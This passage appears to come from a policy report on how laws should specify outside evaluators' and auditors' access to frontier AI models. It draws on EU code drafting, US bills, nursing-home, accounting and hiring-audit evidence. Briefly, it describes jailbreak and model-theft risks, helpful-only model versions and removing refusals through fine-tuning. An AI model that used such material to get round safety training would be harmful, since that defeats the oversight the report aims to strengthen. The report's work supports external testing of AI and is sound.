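Developers and evaluators had already argued over these questions while the EU's code of practice was being drafted. Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds between November 2024 and July 2025, and companies could comment on each draft. Participants cited what companies already did when arguing about what the code should require.

The first draft of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was short and vague about outside testing. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* quotes the draft's promise of "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added much of the missing detail a month later, on 19 December 2024.

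Under the draft, companies would use outside assessors for a risk before release if they couldn't show that their model was no more dangerous than those already on the market, or if they lacked the expertise to judge. The assessors would get sufficient access, information and time, and could report their results independently. Companies would also have to work towards giving more evaluators grey- and white-box access, after weighing the benefits against the security risks. After release, companies with closed models would provide "secure and non-restrictive access" for independent testing. The draft's suggested measures of success included giving assessors access within 30 days of a formal request and letting them publish after 60 days' notice.

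#### Who objected to "non-restrictive" access?

One response, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, argued that these expectations went "far beyond the still-evolving norms" for outside testing. It described those norms as companies giving selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with restrictions to protect security and confidentiality. It also called for the code to recognise other methods, such as outside research and bug bounties, which reward people who report flaws.

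The document doesn't name its author, but the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025) shows that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent it to the country's economics ministry on 10 February 2025.

Microsoft's description of current practice was probably fair, but its description of the draft was less so. The draft applied "non-restrictive" only to models already on the market, and evaluators still had to follow rules of engagement and safeguards against misuse. Microsoft combined this phrase with the time, computing power and engineering support that a different part of the draft promised to evaluators in general, which made the draft sound as if it gave open access to any evaluator who asked.

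Microsoft's argument also shows how companies can benefit from prevailing practice before any law exists. Developers had decided for themselves how much access to give evaluators, and Microsoft, one of those developers, then cited the resulting practice as a reason not to require more. This is an early stage of what Edelman called legal endogeneity. Microsoft could fairly answer that a code based on untested methods might force companies to spend money on poor evaluations.

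#### What changed in the final text

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all the suggested measures of success, including the 30-day target for access. The drafters said they were trying to balance specific commitments against the need to update the code quickly. Microsoft's *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, sent to the German government in April, went further and proposed making outside assessment optional and removing the emphasis on white- or grey-box access. Microsoft argued that the AI Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, and that there were too few expert assessors to support a general requirement.

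Microsoft didn't get its main request. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use independent outside evaluators unless their model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The final version requires outside evaluation in more situations than the second draft did.

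The drafters removed the words "grey-box" and "white-box" from the provisions on evaluators' access and replaced them with more specific wording. Evaluators are to have adequate access, including "as appropriate" to activations, gradients, reasoning traces and a helpful-only model if one exists. The drafters also removed "non-restrictive". For models already on the market, the final code has companies give a suitable number of outside evaluators "adequate free access", including to the versions with the fewest safeguards.

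Existing practice had more influence on the definitions. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, which the European Commission defines as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of the most capable models as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The second draft had left it to the majority of AI safety researchers to judge whether an evaluation method was state of the art. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters said they expected the rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies. If most of those companies accept that evaluators don't need activations, any of them can cite that consensus.

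Several other provisions limit this effect. The code says that companies will often have to meet the state of the art, which it defines as going beyond best practice and doesn't tie to what companies accept. A company that relies on best practice must also keep a justification for the AI Office. Evaluators can also try to influence what counts as the state of the art. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to include the deeper access it recommends, so that developers' habits alone wouldn't define the term.

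Evaluators also lost a protection during drafting. The second draft expressly protected their ability to report results from pre-release tests. The final provisions on those tests bar companies from storing or analysing evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and require that evaluators reach their conclusions free from company control. But they don't expressly give evaluators a right to publish those conclusions, so a contract could still include a condition like the one METR accepted for GPT-5.

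### Access or frequency in Massachusetts?

OpenAI and Google disagreed with Anthropic over the Massachusetts bill, which would make outside evaluations compulsory. The bill gives companies more to dispute about how often evaluations happen than about how much access evaluators get. Its "reasonably necessary" access clause largely repeats what Illinois had already enacted for auditors, but the Illinois act has no equivalent to the requirement for an evaluation at least every 120 days. A company could accept the access clause and still object to being evaluated three times a year.

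Each evaluation takes up staff time, computing power and secure facilities, so a company that has to arrange more of them may try to give less access each time. But much of this goes into setting up the first evaluation. A company that has built a secure environment and agreed standard terms can reuse them 120 days later.

Requiring regular evaluations could also improve the evaluators' bargaining position. In a voluntary system, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's requests can release its model without an outside test. Under the Massachusetts bill, it would have to hire an evaluator, and few organisations are qualified. But the developer could still pick the one that asked for the least access.

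## What goes wrong when the law lists the items?

A list would spare evaluators much of this bargaining, but lists go out of date, and companies can follow the wording while defeating its purpose. Companies may also treat the legal minimum as the most they have to give, and inspectors may tick off the items without thinking about what they find.

A review published by the UK government found little systematic research comparing detailed rules with general goals, partly because regulators nearly always mix the two. Some of the best evidence comes from nursing homes, company accounts and hiring software.

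### Ticking boxes in nursing homes

In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for nursing homes, such as a "homelike environment" and respect for residents' dignity. The United States had more than 500 federal requirements by 1986, and some states added two or three times as many of their own. Most American inspectors had over a thousand requirements to check.

In *The Politics of Legalism*, John and Valerie Braithwaite (1995) recall expecting that two inspectors using the Australian standards would often rate the same home differently. They changed their minds after testing the standards in 50 homes in New South Wales and Victoria. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the official team, without discussing it with them. The nurse and the team then each rated every standard as met, needing action or needing urgent action.

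Before comparing notes, the nurse and the team gave the same rating for "homelike environment" in 88% of homes. Their total scores had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the scores rose and fell together perfectly. On 12 of the 31 standards, fewer than half the homes passed, and the two sides agreed about failures as often as about passes, so they didn't agree just because most homes passed.

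American inspectors agreed much less. In Wisconsin, state and federal teams visited the same 20 homes about a month apart and recorded 437 violations, but only 8% appeared in both teams' reports. In Tennessee, two state teams visited 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited only a quarter of the regulations the first had cited. American inspectors agreed most at 13 homes in New York and Massachusetts, where two teams inspected at the same time and 58% of the violations appeared in both reports.

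These percentages understate how much the American inspectors agreed, because they count only violations. Suppose two teams check the same home against 500 requirements and each cite 20 violations, but only four are the same. The teams agree on 11% of the violations but on 94% of the requirements, because both passed the home on 464 of them. The difference between the countries was still probably real, since the Australians also agreed about failures. A pilot study in Wisconsin suggests that the length of the American list was part of the problem. When teams of professionals rated nine homes on only 11 criteria, their ratings had a reliability of 0.78.

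#### Why did the long list work badly?

The Braithwaites and their colleagues watched 103 inspections in the two countries. American inspectors couldn't remember a thousand requirements, and one said of the state regulations, "We use 10 percent of them repeatedly." They tended to notice a problem, look for a regulation to cite it under, and mark everything else as met without reading it. A home might get one citation or three for the same problem, depending on how hard the inspectors looked for regulations. Australian teams could discuss all 31 standards and had to explain each rating to the home's managers.

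Detailed instructions also discouraged inspectors from following up what they saw. In New York, the instructions told them to judge whether a bedsore was healing by reading the patient's chart. One inspector instead watched staff treat a patient's bedsore and found that it was getting worse. The officials who evaluated the system counted this as a mistake because the instructions mentioned only the chart. An AI auditor could face a similar problem if a log on the list referred to a record that the list left out.

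#### What did the Australians miss?

Two inspectors can also agree because neither has looked closely. The Braithwaites acknowledge this weakness in the Australian inspections. American inspectors had to check how accurately staff gave out medicines, and often found error rates of 10% or more. Australian inspections consistently missed such errors, and the Braithwaites thought Australia should copy some of these American checks.

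Their samples were also small, and they didn't test whether inspectors from different Australian states agreed with each other. The countries differed in more than the number of standards. In Australia, governments, companies, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the standards, and 93% of the homes' directors had taken a course on them.

Australia's later record was less impressive. Sheehy (2019) reports in *Bupa's nursing home scandal is more evidence of a deep crisis* that 45 of the 72 Australian homes run by the health company Bupa failed health and safety standards. Australia had replaced the 1987 system by then, so these failures don't show how well the original 31 standards worked.

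The comparison with AI is limited because the nursing-home standards described the care residents should receive, not what inspectors could see. Inspectors in both countries could walk around the home and talk to residents. The study therefore doesn't show that an open phrase would get AI evaluators more access than a list. But it suggests that a very long list would use up evaluators' attention, and that a specific item is worth including when inspectors would otherwise miss something dangerous.

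### Obeying the words and defeating the purpose

American nursing homes learned to prepare for inspections. If inspectors counted the residents taking part in activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents to raise the number. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," one administrator explained. The Braithwaites and Toni Makkai later called such behaviour "ritualism" in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), a book about inspections in the United States, England and Australia.

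For decades, one test in American accounting treated a lease as debt if the payments were worth at least 90% of the value of the leased property. A company that wanted to keep the debt off its books could negotiate a lease at 89%, which obeyed the rule but created almost the same obligation as a lease at 90%.

Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at a large accounting firm to describe cases in which they thought a client had tried to use accounting choices to make its profits look higher or lower. The auditors described 515 attempts. Managers were more likely to design a transaction around a standard when it was precise, as in the lease example, and more likely to stretch their own judgement when it was vague. Auditors were less likely to make them correct the accounts in both of these situations.

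The survey therefore shows that managers adapt to whichever kind of standard they face, not that vague standards prevent manipulation. It also covers only the attempts that auditors noticed and remembered. Auditors were more likely to insist on corrections from small clients than from large ones, which is particularly worrying for AI audits because the companies covered by the Illinois act are all large.

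An AI developer could design its records around a list in much the same way. If it had to hand over its written risk reviews, staff could settle the difficult questions in a meeting and write a bland summary. If it had to hand over all its logs, it could delete them after a week. Lawmakers would need to specify what each listed record must contain and how long the company must keep it.

#### Experiments with finance chiefs and auditors

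Experiments give more support to vague standards. Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), in *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards*, asked chief financial officers to make an accounting decision under either a more or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning in the way that most flattered the company, and they agreed with each other more, as the Australian inspectors had. Segovia, Arnold and Sutton (2009), in *Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact*, found that 114 experienced auditors were more willing under detailed rules to let clients manage their earnings. The later experiment in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* fits the same pattern.

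Finance chiefs applying the precise standard reported less aggressively when the company had a strong audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. A list may therefore work better if someone independent can ask why a record is missing or unusually short.

These results may depend on a fear of being second-guessed. A finance chief who breaks the spirit of a vague accounting standard might have to defend the decision to auditors, regulators and a jury. A developer under the Illinois act has much less to fear, so the accounting experiments probably make the act's open-ended access clause look better than it would be in practice.

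#### Do detailed rules protect companies from lawsuits?

Companies and their auditors have a reason to like detailed accounting rules, which may protect them from lawsuits. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that more general standards would bring "litigation uncertainty", according to the magazine *CFO*. Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler tested this in *Rules-Based Accounting Standards and Litigation* (2012) and found that investors were less likely to sue over a violation when the standard was more detailed.

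Experiments with jurors give less clear results. *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?* (Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence, 2011) found that jurors judged auditors more harshly for relying on a general standard. *Are Juries More Likely to Second-Guess Auditors under Imprecise Accounting Standards?* found that jurors second-guessed auditors more under the vague standard if the auditor had allowed cautious accounts, but less if the auditor had allowed aggressive ones.

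A developer might accept a fairly generous list because, once it has handed over everything on the list, it can show that it complied. Companies like detailed accounting rules for the same reason. Under an open standard, someone could decide two years later that the developer should have shared another log.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, prescribes what an AI audit must measure. Employers that use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote must pay for a yearly independent audit and publish a summary. The audit has to report an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group. If the software selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't set a minimum.

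#### Problems with the list

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Nearly all of them covered only the groups that the law required. The law didn't require audits to cover age or disability, although hiring software could easily disadvantage older or disabled applicants. But most of these employers would probably have published nothing without the law, so it may have increased what they reported even though it also limited it.

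The prescribed ratio was also open to interpretation. It compares each group with the most-selected group, so by definition it can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer doesn't have enough real data, but define it only as data that isn't historical. Some audits used random computer-generated scores. In another case, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. Nobody can tell from such an audit whether the software discriminates, even though it contains the required numbers.

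Missing information made even the audits of real applicants hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 if all these applicants belonged to a single group, which they recognise is an extreme assumption. If these applicants resembled the others, the figure would be 28%.

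#### Problems with scope

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. They found 18 audits and 13 required notices to job applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it applies only to software that will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's rules define this phrase with three tests. One is whether the employer gives the software's score more weight than any other factor, which an outsider can't see. Two employers could use identical software and reasonably reach different conclusions about whether they needed an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

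The small number of audits is therefore weak evidence against lists. There were few audits mainly because each employer decided for itself whether the law covered it, with little chance that anyone would check. The Illinois act is less vulnerable to this problem because revenue and computing power determine which companies need an audit.

Some employers may also have withheld unfavourable results. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed by Lara Groves and colleagues for a 2024 companion study said that many, perhaps most, products on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

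#### Problems with access

The same interviews showed that auditors had trouble getting data. The law places duties on employers, but the companies that sell the software often hold the data and don't have to cooperate. Confidentiality agreements between employers and vendors also made access harder. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. Auditors had little guidance on which data to use, and one admitted that it would be easy to pick applicants who would make a client's software look fair.

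A better access list might have prevented some of this. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules specify what auditors must report but leave open how they get access to the software. Local Law 144 gives auditors almost no right to the material they need to produce the required results. An access duty for AI evaluators could repeat this mistake if it applied only to the developer and another company held the logs.

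#### Problems with enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The city department responsible had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When they made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the right department.

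The department decided whether companies had broken the law without using its workbook for investigating such cases or asking the city's technology office for help, though both were available. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that it has since accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It refused to look for violations unless someone complained, and it refused to fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, conducts many of these bias audits and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement.

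| What went wrong | Main cause | Would an open phrase have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits covered only the required groups | The list | Perhaps, if someone had pressed employers to do more |
| Auditors used random scores | The list, which hardly defined test data | Perhaps, if a regulator had rejected them |
| Few employers published audits | Scope | No, employers were already interpreting a vague phrase |
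| Auditors struggled to get data from vendors | No access duty on vendors | Only if it applied to vendors |
| The city missed most potential violations | Enforcement | No |

Precise requirements did have one advantage here. Because the law specified much of what companies had to do, the state's auditors could go through 32 companies' audits and count 17 potential violations that the city had missed. That would have been harder if the law had only required companies to be "reasonable".

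### How quickly would an AI access list go out of date?

No law has used a fixed list of what AI evaluators can access for long enough to show how quickly such a list becomes outdated. But since 2023 researchers have published lists of the access they want, and comparing those with later requests gives a rough idea of what a well-informed drafter would have missed.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published safety research and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. Casper and colleagues argued for white-box and outside-the-box access in a paper published in January 2024. The table compares the main items in these two papers with what evaluators and auditors wanted or used in 2026.

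| Item | 2023 and early 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Both papers | Apollo, Charnock |
| Activations and other internals | Both papers | Apollo, Charnock |
| Probabilities of possible next words | Both papers | Still part of the usual definition of grey-box access |
| Different versions of a model | Bucknall and Trager, as families of related models | Apollo and Charnock, as versions with fewer safeguards |
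| A model that doesn't change during testing | Bucknall and Trager | Brundage |
| Documentation and internal test results | Casper | Brundage |
| Raw reasoning traces | Not a main item | Apollo, Charnock |
| A way to edit the model's reasoning during a test | Not a main item | Used in Apollo's experiment with OpenAI |
| Models used only inside the company | Not a main item | METR |
| Records of how the company uses and monitors its own AI | Not a main item | METR |
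| Board minutes, approval emails and staff interviews | Not a main item | Brundage |

All six of the older items were still useful in 2026, so a list written in 2023 would have become outdated mainly by leaving things out. This is less serious than what the earlier cost calculation assumed, which was that new models would make the whole list useless.

But both lists soon had an important gap. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from customers. The release came less than a year after Bucknall and Trager's paper and about eight months after Casper's. A legislature that had copied either list would probably still have been debating it when reasoning traces became important.

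Changes in technology don't explain all the gaps. Companies already had board minutes and approval emails in 2023, and could have used unreleased models internally. The early papers left these out mainly because they were about studying models, while Brundage and METR also wanted to know how companies behaved. A legislature could have updated the list every six months and still left out board minutes, unless it had asked auditors as well as researchers what they needed.

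Two papers are a small sample. Evaluators may turn out not to need some of the newly requested items, or may find easier ways to get the same information. The comparison is better evidence of what lists leave out than of what the law should require.

#### Can better wording make a list last longer?

A drafter could describe an item by what it does instead of naming the current technology. A duty written in 2023 to provide "all text the model generates, including text that customers don't see" would have covered reasoning traces before most companies produced them. The phrase "most capable frontier models" in the Massachusetts bill has a similar advantage.

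A legal right to deeper access also stays useful for longer as models change. An evaluator with a right to full white-box access in 2023 would not have needed a new one to study later reasoning models. It could have run the model, read and edited its reasoning, and trained it to stop refusing requests. However, this access would have increased the risk of theft and made more work for evaluators who needed only a simple test.

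The list in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill includes a model's weights, so government evaluators could generate reasoning traces themselves even though the list doesn't mention traces. But they couldn't learn from the weights what the developer's AI agents did last month or who approved the model's release. To find that out, officials would have to rely on the broader duty that accompanies the list.

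## Which parts of an access duty suit a rule, and which a standard?

Drafters can use rules for some parts of an access duty and standards for others. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) suggested choosing separately for each requirement, based on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows how to reduce it, and how closely companies' interests match the public's. They preferred an abstract duty to evaluate models because testing was "currently more art than science". But they wanted duties to share information to be quite specific, because it was fairly clear what governments should ask for and companies had commercial reasons to withhold it.

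An access duty is closer to a duty to share information than to a duty to run a particular test. A law can require a developer to share a model's raw reasoning without telling the evaluator what to do with it. But a law that prescribed how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons could go out of date within months. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview from a US digital-rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

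### Who gets access, and to what?

Conflicts of interest suit a rule. A law can exclude an evaluator that owns shares in the developer or earns more than a set percentage of its income from it, and anyone with the accounts can check. Competence is harder to define in advance, because a requirement of ten years' experience would exclude most people who test AI models. A standard works better there, as long as the developer doesn't apply it. X decided which researchers qualified for its data, and accepted fewer than one in twenty. A public body could instead approve an evaluator once, for every developer. The main danger is that the approval process would favour established firms that are good at paperwork, in a field that already has few evaluators.

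Access to model versions also suits a rule, if the rule describes the versions by what they do. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an audit correctly finds that a company's flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier version elsewhere in the company. A rule could cover the company's most capable model, the version it plans to release, and a helpful-only version with as few safeguards as possible. Evaluators shouldn't have to prove that they need the helpful-only version, because they can't know what they will learn from it until they have tested it. But someone testing ordinary programming skills may have no use for it, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack. The developer should therefore have to supply it only when the evaluator asks.

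Access to information about how the model works needs both rules and standards. Reasoning traces help with most tests, so a rule can require them. The case for log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, depends more on the test. They let an evaluator get reliable results from fewer samples, but Charnock and colleagues note that they can also help someone work out the model's size and design. Activations and fine-tuning raise the same problem more sharply. A standard, or a default that the developer can challenge, suits all three better than a fixed entitlement.

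But the law shouldn't let a developer swap one kind of access for another. Charnock and colleagues argue that the different kinds aren't substitutes. An evaluator looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, may need to see the model's internals even if it has a full description of the training data.

Documents and staff matter most to auditors. Companies could easily avoid a rule that named particular documents, such as "the risk review", by renaming them or putting less in them. A rule could instead require access to whatever records show who approved a release and what evidence they had, and give the auditor a right to interview those people. A standard can cover the rest, because companies organise their records differently. Even a well-written rule could make staff write less candidly, as the FDA feared with drug companies' internal audits. A company could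 also have its lawyers commission the most sensitive reviews and then claim legal privilege over them.

Time is the easiest part of an access duty to set by rule. The EU code's 20 business days is a reasonable starting point because, according to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The period should begin once the evaluator has working access. A fixed number will be too long for some minor updates, and the developer may change the model before the 20 days are over.

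A duty to provide "enough computing power to run and repeat the tests" is better than a fixed amount, which would go out of date much faster. The law should also settle who pays. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science expects that outside evaluators will often lack resources, and warns that tests can seriously misjudge a model's abilities when too little effort goes into bringing them out. If evaluators have to buy their own computing power, some will run fewer tests and report that the model seems safe.

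### On what conditions?

Security conditions mostly suit a standard, because attackers change their methods. A few basic precautions can be rules, such as login details that expire when the evaluation ends. Beyond those, the law can require conditions to be reasonable and forbid certain kinds, such as any that prevent the evaluator from completing the test. A developer could still invent burdensome precautions, but a statutory list of approved ones would soon omit something important.

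Publication needs a firmer rule, because every company would like a favourable report. OpenAI gave METR deeper access to GPT-5 on the condition that it could approve METR's report before publication. A law can guarantee the right to publish conclusions, set a period for the company's comments, and list the grounds for removing text. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Deciding whether a particular passage would help a criminal still takes judgment, and the company shouldn't make that decision alone. However, a company that can't control publication may answer optional questions less freely.

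For disputes, a rule should set the deadline and the decision-maker, while a standard should govern whether an item is necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose quick escalation and independent mediation. A mediator can help two sides that both want an agreement, but can't force a developer to hand anything over. A regulator could, though it would need technically skilled staff for what might be only a few disputes a year.

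### Mixed forms and how they fail

Most of these elements need some combination of a rule and a standard. Drafters have at least five ways to combine them.

#### Example lists

In *Catalogs*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2014) defend the example list as a third form of law, alongside rules and standards. Their "catalog" lists specific items with something in common and adds a residual category, such as "and the like", which lets courts include similar items. They argue that catalogs divide power better between the legislature and the courts, because each keeps its own role.

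An AI access duty needs carefully chosen examples. If the list mentions only weights, activations and reasoning traces, a company could argue that it covers things that belong to a model, and not board minutes. Adding one internal document and one interview would make that argument much weaker, although judges differ on how far examples limit a general phrase such as "and the like". Parchomovsky and Stein rely on courts to extend the list, but where nobody goes to court, the company decides what the phrase covers.

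#### A floor with an open duty

A floor is most useful when it guarantees items that companies would otherwise refuse to provide. The unredacted reports in the Illinois act are a weak floor, because an auditor could probably have obtained them anyway. The usual worry about floors is that companies will never provide more than the minimum.

#### A default that needs written reasons

When a contract leaves something out, courts usually fill the gap with what most people would have agreed. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989) that a term one side dislikes can be better, because that side then has to speak up and reveal what it knows. They called such a term a penalty default.

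In the English case *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), a mill stood idle because a carrier delivered its broken shaft late. The court refused to award the mill its lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect that loss. Under that rule, a miller who wants full compensation has to tell the carrier what a delay would cost, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

An access law could use the same idea by requiring a developer to provide activations unless it explains in writing why it can't and what would work instead. The developer knows far more about the risks and alternatives than the evaluator does, and this default gives it a reason to share that knowledge, since it must provide the activations if it says nothing. But unlike a party to a contract, who needs the other side's agreement to change a default term, the developer could depart from this default on its own.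 It might write "commercially sensitive" beside every item, so written reasons are useful only if someone reads them and can reject them.

#### A list that an agency revises

A legislature can leave the list to an agency and set a date for each revision. The agency can act faster than the legislature, and the date keeps it from forgetting to revise the list. But companies may lobby over every revision, and evaluators could wait nearly a year for an obvious addition. If the agency misses its deadline, the old list should stay in force, because otherwise the duty could lapse just because the agency was short-staffed.

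Schuett and colleagues favoured leaving such details to whoever has the expertise, can update the text easily and shares the public's interests. Private standards bodies often have more expertise than regulators, but they can be slow when every member has to agree and may depend heavily on the industry.

#### Decisions case by case

Under the EU's method, officials specify the access for each evaluation. This avoids most cases where the access doesn't fit the evaluation, but it takes a lot of officials' time and doesn't help private evaluators whose work the officials haven't ordered.

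### Could a law borrow a published scheme?

Instead of writing its own list, a legislature could refer to one that specialists have already prepared.

#### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At higher levels, auditors see more of the company's work and rely less on its claims. The paper's cost estimates below are very uncertain, and the readiness dates are forecasts from January 2026.

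| Level | Duration | Typical access | Estimated cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an interface, with reasoning traces; some internal information; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, records of decisions, interviews across the company | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
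| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models and authority to examine any process | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 would be affordable. A developer that needed an evaluation every 120 days, as in the Massachusetts bill, would pay roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million a year, which is less than 0.4% of revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million.

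AAL-1 is better suited to evaluators than to auditors. At this level, auditors largely take a company's statements at face value and can't detect deliberate concealment. The paper's example of an AAL-1 finding is that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. Its example for AAL-2 is that the company followed its own release procedure, which is much closer to what an Illinois auditor has to check. But an AAL-2 exercise lasts months, so under a 120-day schedule one would hardly end before the next began.

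A law that required "AAL-1" access without defining it would cause the same confusion over labels as one that required "grey-box access". AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of each word, but the similarly named AL1 in the scheme by Charnock and colleagues doesn't.

#### Matching access to security

Hurel and colleagues developed their scheme at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google supported the project. Their matrix rates each type of access against risks such as model theft, jailbreaks (tricking a model into ignoring its safety training) and stolen login details. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

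| Type of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

Even an ordinary interface carries some risk of theft, because someone can send huge numbers of queries and train a copy of the model on the answers. Hurel and colleagues conclude that every type of access needs protection, and that access that allows changes to the model's internals is the most dangerous. For each risk, they suggest technical, procedural and contractual precautions. The developer is responsible for all the technical ones, such as secure environments that prevent anyone from exporting weights,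 and shares responsibility for most of the others with the evaluator.

The scheme would improve arguments about security by making the developer identify a particular risk and explain why the matching precaution wasn't enough. In one of the paper's examples, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023, and the full weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong reason not to send evaluators the weights, but it does little to justify stopping them from running tests on the company's own computers.

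The matrix isn't enough to decide whether a developer should grant access, though, because it rates the danger of each type of access but not how much an evaluator would learn from it. A company could quote the high ratings and ignore the benefits. The matrix also has no separate row for helpful-only models, whose main danger is misuse of their answers. Hurel and colleagues describe their ratings as indicative and want regular reviews. A regulator could reasonably use the matrix as guidance, but it is too provisional to put in a statute.

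#### From principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues recommended starting with broad principles and adding rules as good practice emerged, but they attached conditions. Regulators would need powers to investigate, would have to watch closely how companies applied the principles, and should urgently build up expertise. Illinois has adopted the broad wording "reasonably necessary" with little of this supervision.

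They also said they might favour more rules if adequate safety measures already existed, or if people outside the companies could improve those measures just as well. For access, both conditions have come closer to being met since 2024. Evaluators have published itemised lists, and several developers have supplied helpful-only models and raw reasoning. Rules could now replace principles, at least for these items.

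Rules can also stop being useful. Schuett and colleagues describe how US nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements, then moved towards broader goals from the 1990s because the requirements were burdensome and hadn't prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island. Whoever keeps an access list should be able to remove items as well as add them.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines several of these forms. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any law. "The office" means a regulator with technical staff, which some jurisdictions would have to create.

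1. A developer must give an approved evaluator or auditor the access it reasonably needs to carry out its task under this Act.
2. If an evaluator asks, this access must include at least:
   - the developer's most capable model, the version it plans to release, and a version with as few safeguards as possible, which the developer must make if it has none
   - all text that these models generate, including text that customers don't see
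   - an inventory of the model versions, tools and test results that the developer used to assess the same risks
   - 20 business days of working access, with enough computing power, at the developer's expense, to run and repeat the tests.
3. If an auditor asks, this access must include at least the records that show who made each decision under audit and what evidence they had, and interviews with those people.
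4. The developer must answer any other request within five business days. If it refuses, it must give written reasons and offer the closest alternative. If it doesn't answer in time, it must provide the item.
5. The developer may set reasonable security conditions. They may not withhold anything in paragraphs 2 and 3, or prevent the evaluator or auditor from completing its task.
6. The office must decide any dispute within ten business days. The 20 days stop running during a dispute. A developer that ignores the decision must pay a daily penalty.
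7. The evaluator or auditor may publish its conclusions, with a list of what it requested and what the developer refused. Only the office may remove details, and only to protect security or trade secrets.
8. The office must review paragraphs 2 and 3 every year and may change them by regulation. Nothing in them limits paragraph 1.

The floor excludes the model weights because an evaluator can do a lot through a well-designed interface, and one that needs more access can ask for it under paragraph 4.

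#### The evaluator asks for a helpful-only model

In the earlier dispute over a test for biological weapons risk, the Massachusetts evaluator had to argue that a helpful-only version was "reasonably necessary". Under this clause, it only has to ask for one, and the developer can't refuse by saying that its own test results are sufficient or that no such version exists.

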